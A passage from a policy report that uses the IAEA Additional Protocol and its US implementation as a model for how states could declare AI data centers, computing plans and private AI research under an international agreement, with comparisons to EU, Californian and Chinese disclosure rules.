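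An AI agreement could use almost the same definitions. If Ruritania took all 20,000 H100s out of Hall A on its imaginary campus, the hall would be closed down but not decommissioned, because its power and cooling would still be there and new chips could arrive the following month. Removing the racks would make little difference, since they are easy to replace. The hall would be decommissioned only when Ruritania had removed or disabled the equipment that powered and cooled tens of megawatts of computers, and no chips were left there, even in boxes.

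Few large halls are likely to reach that stage soon. Barkr reports that demand for computing power exceeds supply by so much that data centers face almost no risk of closure. An owner who empties a hall is probably making room for newer chips, and a yearly update could miss the change. The operator of a closed-down hall should therefore have to give notice before any chips come back, as a state does before it reprocesses waste. The Protocol's 180 days' notice for waste would be too long for a commercial data center, but the 14 days in the draft by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors time to attend the delivery.

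## Ten-year plans and national AI computing plans

Article 2.a.(x) is almost the only part of the expanded declaration about the future. A state must declare its general plans for developing its nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research, once the "appropriate authorities" have approved them. Governments already publish plans for AI computing, so this may be the easiest article for an AI agreement to copy. But a state can easily comply with the article while revealing very little.

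### What a state declares

According to the IAEA's guidelines, the appropriate authorities are the government bodies responsible for long-range planning of the fuel cycle. A private company's plan counts only after one of them has approved it. Each entry names a stage of the fuel cycle and briefly describes the intended results, the schedule and the locations. If planned research is unrelated to the state's own nuclear programme, the state should explain why it is doing the research.

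A project stays in a state's declared plans until it is far enough along that the state owes the IAEA early design information. The state notes this in an update and then removes the project from its plans. Planned research likewise moves to the research declaration when it begins.

Ruritania's first declaration, from October 2001, includes these plans:

- prospect for uranium in one province, develop a mine in another by 2006, and look for thorium with another state, Exportania, until 2007,
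- test laser enrichment in a laboratory,
- build three reactors of about 1,200 MW each in the west of the country, with a final decision by early 2002,
- start building a 900 MW reactor at an existing site by the end of 2002.

In its update the following May, Ruritania plans two western reactors instead of three and chooses a larger design of 1,300 MW, which reduces the planned capacity there from about 3,600 MW to 2,600 MW. It gives no reason for the change. The latest date in either declaration is 2007, so even the IAEA's own sample ten-year plan extends only about six years ahead.

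### What the IAEA does with the plans

The IAEA uses the plans to schedule its own work and to check whether a state's present activities generally fit its stated direction. Some of Ruritania's activities do fit. All its planned reactors use ordinary water and need enriched uranium, so the laser research has a plausible civil purpose.

Other activities fit the plan less well. None of the planned reactors needs heavy water, so the plan does not explain why Ruritania is expanding its heavy-water plant. Reactors of these types don't normally run on thorium, yet Ruritania is keeping thorium for reactor fuel and looking for more.

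The IAEA can ask a state to clarify its ten-year plan, but the plan gives the agency no special right to visit the places it covers. Article 5 of the IAEA's model text lists the declarations that give inspectors access to a location, and the ten-year plan is not among them. Inspectors with a question about a planned site where nothing has been built could still ask to take environmental samples there, but the samples would probably tell them very little.

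### From all known plans to approved ones

Rosenthal and colleagues show that the article narrowed during the negotiations. The first draft covered all plans for the national fuel cycle, with locations when known. The second covered plans that the state owned, funded or authorised, and any others it knew of. The third no longer covered plans the state only knew of, which excluded most private plans. Germany and Brazil still wanted to delete the article, while the Netherlands, Australia, the UK and the Czech Republic argued for keeping it.

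The Secretariat left the planning period open when it explained the 1996 proposal, giving five or ten years as examples, and asked states to report any limits on what they had covered. The final text set the period at ten years and limited the duty to "general" plans that the authorities had approved. It also dropped the mention of locations, although the guidelines call for them.

The approval rule is the article's main weakness. A state can avoid declaring a project by calling it a feasibility study until it is ready to build. A secret programme that a president approved personally might never go through a planning body. States can also change their plans without breaching their obligations, as long as they report the change by the next deadline.

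This problem is less serious for nuclear facilities because states must send early design information as soon as a decision to build is made. AI has no equivalent requirement, so an AI agreement would have to define more carefully when a plan becomes reportable.

### National AI computing plans

Published AI computing plans differ in almost every respect that matters for a declaration. Here are six:

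| Plan | Who is behind it | Dates | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Research Resource | The government, with its own money | 2025–2030 | From 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" |
| UK: data centers | A government forecast; companies would build most of them | By 2030 | From about 2 GW to at least 6 GW |
| EU: AI gigafactories | The European Commission, which wants companies to build them | Bidding opened in July 2026 | Up to seven, each with at least 100,000 AI chips |
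| India: IndiaAI Mission | The cabinet | Five years from 2024 | At least 10,000 AI chips |
| China: computing infrastructure action plan | Six government departments | 2023–2025 | More than 300 exaFLOPS of computing of all kinds |
| US: Stargate | OpenAI and other companies, which announced it at the White House | Four years from 2025 | $500 billion |

None of these plans extends ten years ahead, and the Chinese target date has already passed. They also measure different things: arithmetic speed, electricity, chips and money, so analysts could not add them up or rank them without many assumptions.

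The UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) defines an exaFLOP as a quintillion calculations per second but does not specify how many bits each calculation uses, so the number of chips needed to meet its 420-exaFLOPS target is unclear. In 16-bit arithmetic, the target would equal about 425,000 H100s. But chip makers often advertise a higher speed, for 8-bit arithmetic in which the chip can skip half the work because the numbers are zero. At that speed, the target equals only about 106,000 H100s. The lower figure is probably right, because Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the programme in 2025, had about 5,400 chips of roughly the H100's speed and was advertised at 21 exaFLOPS.

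According to *EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), the EU has 19 AI data centers running, and each gigafactory would be about four times as powerful as one of them. Seven gigafactories would therefore add the equivalent of about 28 existing centers, giving the EU about two and a half times its present capacity. This is consistent with the Commission's expectation that capacity will "more than double".

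It is less certain that anyone will build the gigafactories. The Commission wants €10 billion of public money to attract another €20 billion from private investors, but only about €1 billion is committed so far, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The EU has already changed the plan once, raising the number of sites to seven after strong interest from companies, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

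Governments can also cut their plans and restore them within a year. In August 2024 the UK halted a large supercomputer project in Edinburgh. The industry association techUK later cited the decision as an example of inconsistent policy. In June 2025 the government promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in the same city. Under the Protocol's timetable, the UK would have reported the cancellation by 15 May 2025, less than a month before that promise.

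### An entry for the UK

The AI Research Resource is the best candidate in the table for a specimen entry, since it has a government decision, a budget and a target behind it. It gives researchers, companies and public bodies access to AI chips. An entry in the Protocol's style might look like this:

- Stage: public computing for AI research.
- Plan: expand from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030, or from about 5,300 to 106,000 H100-equivalents.
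- Approved by: the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than £1 billion.
- Means: dedicated AI supercomputers and rented cloud computing.
- Locations: Cambridge, where an upgrade will make one machine six times as powerful; further locations to follow in updates.
- Planned research: medicine, materials, nuclear fusion and the safety of AI models, among other subjects.
- Related plan: the Edinburgh supercomputer, due in 2027.

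*UK AI Innovation boost as government invests £36m* (techUK, 2026) describes the £36 million Cambridge upgrade. The rest of the information, except the conversion to H100-equivalents, comes from the roadmap.

An analyst could check the plan against exporters' reports. If exporters reported sending 300,000 H100s to British public research centers, the plan would be incomplete. The analyst would have to avoid counting rented chips twice, because the private company housing them would declare them too.

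The entry would still leave out nearly all of the country's future AI capacity. Running and cooling 106,000 H100s would take roughly 150 to 215 MW at the rates of power use inspectors might assume for a large campus. That is about 3 percent of the 6 GW the UK government thinks the country will need, and newer chips would need less power for the same computing. The government also expects public systems to be only a small share of the total.

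Private projects would count under the Protocol's rule only if the authorities had approved them, and in the UK it is not obvious which approval would qualify. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament, describes several candidates. The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, areas that can support data centers of more than 500 MW. Developers of large projects can opt to have ministers decide their planning applications. Since October 2026, developers that meet certain voluntary standards have also been able to get faster access to the electricity grid for "strategic" projects.

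An AI Growth Zone is a government decision and would belong in the plan, but the investments inside it are harder to classify. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced new money for one of the five zones. It may be better to record such money as an announcement until the investor applies for a permit or signs a construction contract.

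### How far ahead to look

Ten years is too long for a plan that counts chips. If the total computing capacity of AI chips sold each year kept doubling every nine months, it would grow 16-fold in three years and about 10,000-fold in ten. Growth may well slow long before then, but a government that misjudged the date of the slowdown by only nine months would get its sales forecast wrong by a factor of two. Most of today's chips will also be out of use by 2036.

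For electricity, however, Clark and colleagues report that it can take years just to get permission to connect to the British grid. The UK Government wants its growth zones to keep expanding into the 2030s and is considering a small nuclear reactor for one of them. A plan covering only three years could leave out the reactor until it was well under construction.

An AI agreement could therefore ask for two documents. The following comparison is an illustration and does not come from a published proposal.

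| | Ten-year power plan | Rolling three-year project plan |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an entry | The government approves a plan or a forecast | A developer applies for a grid connection, a construction permit or a permit for generators |
| Contents | Gigawatts for AI, by region and source | Each building's power supply, owner and opening date; its chips once someone has ordered them |
| Updates | Yearly | Quarterly |
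| What could check it | Budgets, energy plans | Permit files, satellite images, equipment orders |
| Main weakness | The state can delay approval or change its mind | Developers may apply for projects they never build |

States should start reporting a project plan when the project applies for approval, because waiting until it is approved may be too late. With yearly updates like the Protocol's, much of a computing campus could be running before the state had to report approving it.

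Grid applications alone would not be enough to trigger declarations. Under the new British rules, "exceptionally strategic" data centers can run on their own gas turbines or other generators while they wait for a grid connection, and a developer in another country might never apply for one. The trigger therefore has to include every source of power, and inspectors would still need satellite images to find developers that had not applied for any permit.

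### Overstating and understating

Early warning is the main reason to want such plans. If Ruritania declared a 1 GW campus three years before it opened, other governments could ask what it was for before construction began. Under an agreement that capped computing power, they could object before Ruritania had spent the money.

Governments have reasons to overstate or understate their plans. A government that wants investors has reason to announce more than it can build. A state might also exaggerate to prepare an excuse, just as a large reactor programme on paper can justify a large enrichment plant. But a government that feared a rival's reaction, or an air strike, would rather declare too little.

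Exaggerated plans could do harm by prompting rivals to speed up their own construction. A rival that believed the EU's plan, for example, would expect it to add at least 700,000 advanced chips, although most of the money is still uncommitted. Each project should therefore have a status, such as forecast, funded, permitted or under construction, with a separate total for each status.

Understating plans is easier to discourage. The agreement could bar a large data center from opening unless it had been in the state's project plan for at least a year. A state that left a data center out of its plan would then have to delay opening it or break a specific rule, whereas under Article 2.a.(x) it could say that its plans had changed.

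That rule would give states another reason to exaggerate, since listing a project would be free and would keep the option open. Tying each entry to a permit application helps a little, because applications take money and usually some land. States could also report each year how much of the listed capacity had opened on time. If Ruritania listed 3 GW every year and opened 300 MW, analysts would learn to discount its plans. They would then have to watch the building sites closely, because Ruritania's list would look the same in a year when it did build 3 GW.

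## Private activity and the duty of reasonable effort

The Protocol is a little stricter about a private company's research than about its plans. If a company studies enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain waste without nuclear material or state involvement, Article 2.b.(i) requires the state to make "every reasonable effort" to report the work. Article 2.a.(i), which covers research involving the state, has no such qualification.

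Few countries had much private research on enrichment in 1997. In AI, companies do most of the leading research, so an agreement that copied the protocol's split between state and private research would apply only the weaker duty of reasonable effort to the research that matters most.

### Where the line falls

The IAEA's guidelines ask for almost the same entry under both articles, on the same dates. Four of Ruritania's entries show how it sorts them:

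| Research | Who does it and who pays | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility of laser enrichment | A government laboratory, with private money | 2.a.(i) |
| Simulation of reactor fuel | The University of Ruritania, with money from private utilities and a ministry | 2.a.(i) |
| Design of a reprocessing system | The University of Ruritania; the entry names no sponsor | 2.b.(i) |
| New lasers for enriching uranium | A private company, Central Laser Research | 2.b.(i) |

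Two of these projects are about laser enrichment. Ruritania would plainly break its protocol if it left out the government laboratory's study, but if it left out the company's lasers, the IAEA would have to argue that the government had not tried hard enough to find out about them.

The duties also differ in geographic scope. Under the IAEA's model text, a state declares its own research "carried out anywhere" but private research only on its own territory. If Central Laser Research opened a laboratory in Uratopia, Uratopia would have to report it. Once a location is declared, inspectors have the same rights there whether the research is private or the state's own.

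### How negotiators settled on the phrase

The Secretariat's first draft, in 1995, covered all fuel-cycle research that did not involve nuclear material, "to the extent known" to the state. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Germany objected that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for such work, and that most of it needed no registration or licence. Germany wanted to know which information a state had to supply without fail.

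The third draft, in 1996, covered private research only on enrichment, reprocessing and waste, but made reporting it a firm duty. Canada said it would have difficulty providing information on research. Japan said governments could not usually obtain this information from companies or guarantee that it was correct, and proposed that states make "all reasonable endeavors" within their existing laws.

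Germany and Belgium went further in July 1996 and suggested making the whole declaration subject to national law. The Secretariat replied that this would let a state neutralise the Protocol through legislation. In October it added that a state joining a treaty undertakes to bring its laws into line with it, and cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking it.

The Secretariat's argument refutes the case for the national-law exemption but only partly addresses Japan's point. A government can pass every law it needs and still be unaware of a project in a small company's workshop, or receive a false report about it.

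Germany then proposed moving private research to the weaker article, where states would report it only if the IAEA asked. The US and most other speakers opposed this. The chairman moved private research anyway in his next draft but kept the reporting automatic, and nobody objected to the change in January 1997.

Mexico still worried that "every reasonable effort" was imprecise and might create loopholes. The UK wanted it understood that the phrase was a serious obligation, and the chairman kept the phrase on the basis that it implied a very serious effort. When the committee discussed using the same words for inspectors' access, Australia preferred "all possible measures", but the US and three other states accepted "every reasonable effort" because they thought it carried considerable legal weight.

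Mexico had a point, because the understanding about a serious effort is in the committee's records and not in the Protocol, which lists no steps a government must take. A government that had never asked its companies about their research could hardly claim to have made every reasonable effort. But it is much less clear what a government should do if it asks and a company refuses to answer.

### Why other private research dropped out

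A state does not have to report private research on reactor design, fuel fabrication or uranium conversion if it involves no nuclear material. The third draft removed such research from the reporting requirement, and several states then asked for further cuts. Argentina wanted to keep only enrichment and reprocessing, while Egypt and Slovakia wanted to remove all research without nuclear material, including the state's own.

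Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the omission to the negotiators' concern about constitutions and private business. Without some compromise, states would have had to extend government control to many activities they did not regulate. The three areas that remained are the ones closest to weapon material.

The loss is tolerable for reactors because a company with a new design cannot build it without dealing with its government, which must then send design information to the IAEA. Most countries have no equivalent checkpoint for AI.

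A similarly short list for an AI agreement should therefore include the research that other declarations would miss, such as methods for training a model with less computation or for spreading training across many small sites. Private research on chip design could more safely be left out, because the new chips would eventually appear in factories' production reports.

### Three developers without a licence

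Here is how the Protocol's test of state involvement, "funded, specifically authorized or controlled", might apply to AI companies. The cases are invented.

Suppose a defence ministry pays a company to adapt the company's general-purpose model for planning military supplies. The state funds this work and so has a firm duty to declare it. The company trained the original model with investors' money, so that research is private and falls under the duty of reasonable effort.

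It is harder to classify a new training method that the company develops for the ministry and then uses in all its products. In 1997 the chairman agreed with the UK that Article 2.a.(i) covered all research linked in any way to the state, and on that reading it covers the method. But if the ministry only buys subscriptions, as any customer might, treating those purchases as funding for the company's research seems wrong.

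The firm duty would therefore apply to the military work that a government least wants to describe, while the company's larger commercial projects would fall under the weaker duty of reasonable effort. Short, general entries and managed access would help with the military work but would not correct this imbalance.

If a city government owns a Chinese laboratory, all the laboratory's listed research falls under the firm duty to declare. Local governments have to count as the state, or a country could avoid the duty by moving its programmes to the provinces.

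Subsidies would bring in many private companies too. A notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), invites companies that develop or use large models to apply for vouchers towards the cost of renting AI computing. Ruritania's reactor simulation falls under Article 2.a.(i) even though a ministry pays only part of the cost, so a voucher could bring a company's work into scope too. It would make sense to count only the projects that used the voucher, since a small subsidy does not give the city control over everything a company does.

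If an independent developer uses private donations to train a model on rented chips and then publishes the weights, only the weaker duty applies, and only if the research is in a sensitive area. Other governments can examine the published model, but they cannot learn from the weights how the developer trained it or what else it tried.

If a group's members live in five countries and rent chips in a sixth, each state has to report only the activity on its own territory, and perhaps none will recognise that activity as part of a project. The company that rents out the chips is probably the best source of information about the project, so a reasonable effort should include asking it.

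### How a licence changes the duty

The fourth case is a model provider that needs a licence. The chairman's October 1996 draft covered research the state had "authorized", and the final text changed this to "specifically authorized". An ordinary business licence should therefore not be enough, but the IAEA's guidelines count licensing as a form of state involvement.

Suppose a private company in Ruritania trains large models without any permit. Ruritania only has to make every reasonable effort to report the company's research. Parliament then passes a law requiring a permit for each training run above 10²⁵ operations. The company's next run above that threshold is specifically authorised, so Ruritania must declare the research in it, even though the owners, staff and money are the same. The small experiments that led up to the run needed no permit, so Ruritania still only has to make every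 reasonable effort to report them.

This is sensible because a permit application gives the government the information that Germany and Japan said it lacked. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval for training runs above 10²² operations, so the firm duty would cover nearly all large-scale training.

However, the rule rewards governments that do not regulate. A state that wanted to declare little could rely on informal agreements with its companies and never issue a permit. An AI agreement could avoid this by applying the firm duty to any developer that used more than a certain amount of computation, whoever paid for it. Governments would need the legal power to collect the information, and some already have part of that power.

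### What present laws already collect

The EU, California and China all require some AI developers to disclose information, mainly to protect the public from harmful models. The table compares their disclosure requirements on the subjects that an expanded declaration covers.

| | Computation used in training | Chips and their location | Research before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the model's documentation | Not specifically | Notice that a very large model is in development |
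| California's SB 53 | No figure required | No | Summaries of assessed catastrophic risks from internal use |
| Chinese filing rules | Not on Guangzhou's published list | Not on Guangzhou's published list | Exempt if the developer does not serve the public |

The EU collects the most information about computing. Its rules for models with "systemic risk" apply above 10²⁵ operations, according to a Commission document reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The EU AI Act requires documentation including the computation used, training time and energy consumption. It also mentions "other relevant details", which might include the chips.

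The Commission can check the figure using either the hardware or the model's size, as the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* from the EU's Joint Research Centre explains. A common rule of thumb for the size-based estimate is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six. By this rule, a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

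At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16,000 H100s could train a model with about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 66 days. If the developer reported that the chips had been busy for 90 days, about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations would be unexplained, enough for another model above the EU's threshold. But at 29 percent of their rated speed, the chips would have needed all 90 days for the first model, so the Commission would need the operating records to tell which had happened.

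The European Commission has been able to enforce such requests since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it can demand information and access to a model, impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover, and have a model withdrawn. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission prefers to start with informal technical discussions, but The Next Web notes that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine.

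Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask for additional information only if it needs it to assess compliance with the Act, and filling in an international declaration would not obviously qualify. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company could argue that a model it kept for its own research was exempt.

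The AI Office may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

California's law has a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations. Developers must determine whether a model exceeds it but need not report the total. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the main duties: publishing a safety framework and a report before each new model's release, sending risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting serious safety incidents. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to BillTrack50.

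Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes pre-release reports that cover a model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of risk assessments. Another government would learn little from them about how the company trained the model. The most useful provision for a declaration is in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This covers models the public has never seen, but developers report dangers under it, not research projects.

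California has also dealt with part of the confidentiality problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and that the state may share them with the federal government.

**China** examines models more directly before the public can use them. Under the Guangzhou government's guide for developers, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, developers submit information on training data and how the algorithm works, a safety assessment, lists of blocked keywords, and test accounts with and without the additional content filters. Provincial officials test the model, and national officials review it again before issuing a filing number. The number might make the service "specifically authorized", though officials do not approve the research behind it.

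China's filing system for generative AI services is already large. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* counts 796 filed services by the end of February 2026, and AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* gives 988 by the end of June. Applications that simply use a filed model go through a separate registration.

The focus is on the output a model gives the public. The standard that supports these filings, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), bars developers from using a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It also requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output to be free of listed risks. According to the US research center CSET, requirements from 2024 included a clause on hardware, but it was about supply chain security.

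Article 2 of China's interim measures on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, contains the biggest omission. It exempts companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very large model for its own use without filing anything under these measures.

Peking University asks for much of the information a chip inventory would need. Its internal registration form for large-model projects, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), covers models in development as well as finished ones. On the form, the university asks for the number and maker of the chips used in training, the name of any outside computing provider, and whether that provider is private, foreign or state-owned. It also asks where the servers are, by province within China and by country or region abroad.

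A government would find it hard to argue that asking these questions is beyond a reasonable effort if a university can put them on a form. An AI agreement could define the minimum effort as a law requiring large developers to answer, a yearly request to each of them, and a check of their answers against the records of companies that rent out chips. Mexico's objection would then apply mainly to small developers, for whom the government might have to rely on public sources and on what cloud companies know about their customers.

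## How the United States turned the Protocol into company reporting

A government can reliably declare a private company's work only if it can make the company report it. When the US signed its Additional Protocol on 12 June 1998, it still needed a law to require this reporting and to let IAEA inspectors onto private property. The protocol took effect more than ten years later, on 6 January 2009. Most of the dates below come from *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

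| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The US signs its protocol | 12 June 1998 | |
| The president sends it to the Senate | 9 May 2002 | 3 years 11 months |
| The Senate consents | 31 March 2004 | 1 year 11 months |
| The implementing act becomes law | 18 December 2006 | 2 years 9 months |
| An executive order tells agencies to write rules | 4 February 2008 | 1 year 2 months |
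| The Commerce Department issues its final rule | 31 October 2008 | 9 months |
| The protocol takes effect | 6 January 2009 | 2 months |

### Why it took ten years

Political approval took far longer than writing the rules. The implementing bill reached Congress in November 2003. In early 2004 Arms Control Today reported that the Defense Department was concerned about the extent of the protocol's oversight provisions. The bill became law in 2006 as part of an act on nuclear cooperation with India, which had included it in the Senate's version (Congressional Research Service 2006).

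Nothing forced the US to hurry. Congress's findings in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation* describe acceptance of the Protocol as "completely voluntary" for a nuclear-weapon state. Susan Burk of the State Department argued that inspections in the US would still serve a political purpose by showing American support for the nonproliferation system.

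The U.S. Senate attached two conditions to its consent. Before completing ratification, the president had to certify that security preparations for inspectors' visits, including managed-access procedures and counterintelligence training, would be ready within 180 days. The president also had to certify that officials would finish assessing which secrets each site might expose within the same period.

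The Commerce Department finalized the rules themselves quickly, publishing a draft in July 2008 and issuing the final version that October after receiving comments from one respondent. Governments could save years on an AI agreement by drafting their domestic laws while they negotiate it.

### One company's report

Suppose Lakeside Tube, an imaginary company in Ohio, starts making zirconium tubes for reactor fuel in March 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008), the Commerce Department's rule, sets out what the company must then do.

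Lakeside first has to work out whether the rule covers it. The rule applies to everyone in the US except at places regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, or belonging to the CIA or the departments of Energy, Defense and State. Lakeside handles no nuclear material and has no NRC licence. Making zirconium tubes is on the rule's list of manufacturing activities, which corresponds to the Protocol's Annex I, so the company must report. If it were unsure, it could describe its work to the Bureau and get an answer within ten business days.

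Lakeside needs three of the 17 forms. AP-1 is a certification, AP-2 gives contact details and AP-5 covers manufacturing. The company uses AP-5 to report its location, a brief description of its operations and an estimate of its annual production.

Research is reported on two forms, AP-3 for work with government involvement and AP-4 for private work. The US is only required to make every reasonable effort to report private research, but the company doing that research is legally required to fill in AP-4.

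Lakeside's first report is due on 31 January 2028. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol*, its current guidance for companies, keeps the same January deadline. In later years, Lakeside sends either an update or a form confirming that nothing has changed. Lakeside has 30 days to correct a mistake after discovering it in a report.

Commerce then combines the company reports with information from the NRC and the Department of Energy. The US declaration is due at the IAEA on 15 May, but the president must give Congress 60 days' notice of any location the government wants to add. A list that includes Lakeside must therefore reach Congress by 16 March, leaving officials about six weeks to check the company's report and look for anything that might harm national security.

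NRC licence holders use the same forms under the NRC's own rules. The NRC is also responsible for reports on exports of listed equipment, even from companies it does not otherwise regulate, although Commerce processes the paperwork. If Lakeside sold enough tubes abroad, it would have to follow both agencies' rules.

### A question, a visit and a warrant

Suppose Uratopia confirms receiving far more tubes from Lakeside than the company said it could make. The IAEA asks the US government to explain, and Lakeside has 15 days to send the Bureau more information. If the answer does not explain the difference, the IAEA can ask to visit.

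The Bureau faxes the notice to Lakeside, which has four hours to say whether it consents. The owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason", according to the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The Bureau would then ask a federal judge for an administrative search warrant, normally without the company present. In a sworn statement, the government must show either

- that it has specific evidence that a report was wrong or incomplete and that the location contains evidence of this, or
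- that it chose the location under a reasonable general plan with neutral criteria.

The discrepancy over the tubes might meet the first test. If the statement meets the requirements, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. Withholding consent is lawful, but wilfully obstructing an authorised visit is illegal.

A Commerce official leads the US team that accompanies the inspectors. The inspectors normally may not see prices, personnel files, patent data or unreported research, and they cannot remove a document, photograph or sample without the US team's consent. The US team may not include staff from the federal environmental or workplace-safety agencies, presumably so that companies don't have to fear a second inspection at the same time.

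Lakeside must keep the records behind each report for three years. If it wilfully fails to report, keep records or allow an authorised visit, the act provides for a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Each day it obstructs a visit counts as a new violation. A court can also impose a criminal fine and up to five years in prison.

### Respondents and hours

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected 129 respondents, of which 119 were individual locations and 10 were sites that the NRC licensed. Elsewhere in the same rule it gives a figure of about 156, without explaining the difference. Its estimates of the yearly burden were

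- 2,161 hours for preparing reports, or about 17 per respondent,
- 1,153 hours for two IAEA visits, or about 576 per visit,
- 43 hours for answering the Bureau's own compliance checks.

The total of 3,357 hours would cost industry $139,142 a year, an average of $1,079 per respondent. One visit would take as much time as 34 average yearly reports.

Protecting secrets was expected to be the larger expense. The Department of Energy estimated that its own preparations would cost up to $13.5 million, about a hundred times industry's estimated yearly cost. These forecasts were all made before anyone had filed a report, but based on them, AI companies may have more reason to worry about preparing for inspectors than about filling out the forms.

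### The national security exclusion

Article 1.b of the US protocol, which has no equivalent in the model text, lets the government exclude activities of "direct national security significance" and the places and information associated with them. The US government decides what qualifies, and the IAEA cannot overrule it.

Congress turned this right into a prohibition. Under the U.S. Code, the government may not declare, or let the IAEA inspect, any current or former Defense or Energy Department location of direct national security significance. It also may not give the IAEA classified information. Every agency with a security interest in a location must examine its proposed entry in the declaration, and the president must certify to Congress that they have done so. The act does not define "direct national security significance", so these agencies have wide discretion.

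The act also restricts environmental sampling, which uncovered South Korea's plutonium experiment. Before allowing sampling in the US, the president must determine that it is necessary to help the IAEA detect undeclared activities in a state without nuclear weapons. Congress specified that "setting a good example" does not make sampling necessary, although setting an example was a major reason the US joined the Protocol.

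In an AI law, the word "associated" could make the exclusion too broad. If the armed forces rented a tenth of a commercial data center, the government might withhold information about the whole building. A narrower exclusion would require the government to declare the building's size, power supply and total number of chips, and let it withhold only what the military was doing there.

### The list that Congress printed

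On 7 May 2009 the Government Printing Office mistakenly posted the first draft US declaration on its website. The 266-page document described civilian nuclear sites and activities, including work at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge laboratories. One of its 14 diagrams of buildings or facilities showed the layout of a storage area for highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, and the text gave the building and vault numbers.

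GAO found that every office involved shared some of the blame:

1. The IAEA's software printed "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive" on the pages, a label with no legal force in the US. Commerce could not change it in the software, and no agency added a US marking to each page by hand.
2. The State Department called the contents "Sensitive but Unclassified", a label that not all agencies used. The US government had more than 107 such markings at the time.
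3. Obama (2009) repeated both labels in the message that sent the list to Congress, but did not ask Congress to keep it private.
4. The House parliamentarian read the message but not the list, and ordered it printed because it was unclassified.
5. A House clerk had doubts and locked the document in a safe while she asked for advice. An IAEA official in New York told her, correctly, that each country decides whether to publish its own declaration. After consulting several other people, she sent it to the printers.
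6. The printing office's staff checked the page numbers and format of the scanned list without reading it.

The Federation of American Scientists, which reports on government secrecy, found the document on 1 June and posted a copy. The printing office removed its own version after reporters began asking questions, but copies were still available online in October. The office had also printed more than 900 paper copies, and by December it had about 670 of them in a safe.

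Senator Christopher Bond called the disclosure "a virtual treasure map", according to The Washington Times (2009). Agency officials told GAO that the disclosure did not appear to have damaged national security, since they had already removed the most sensitive information and most of the rest was public. They still thought that putting all the information in one document had made it sensitive. The Federation of American Scientists was surprised that GAO accepted this view and recommended stricter secrecy even though the publication had done no harm.

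The US sent its final declaration to the IAEA on 3 July. GAO recommended that the agencies agree on how to mark and handle future drafts, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2010) later told the Senate that it supported the recommendations.

The implementing act already exempted the information from Freedom of Information Act requests, but Congress still printed it. An AI law would need handling rules for everyone who receives the declaration, including legislators. The officials' point about combining information would also apply, because a complete list of data centers with their chips and power supplies would be more useful to an attacker than scattered planning documents.

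### Federal reporting on AI, 2023 to 2026

The US government came close to creating a reporting system for AI without a treaty. In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure industrial supplies for national defence. Developers of the largest models would report their training plans, security measures and safety test results, and who held the model weights. Anyone with a very large computing cluster would report its location and total computing power.

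In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Commerce proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 100 gigabits per second | Above 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second |
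| Timing | "Ongoing" | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |

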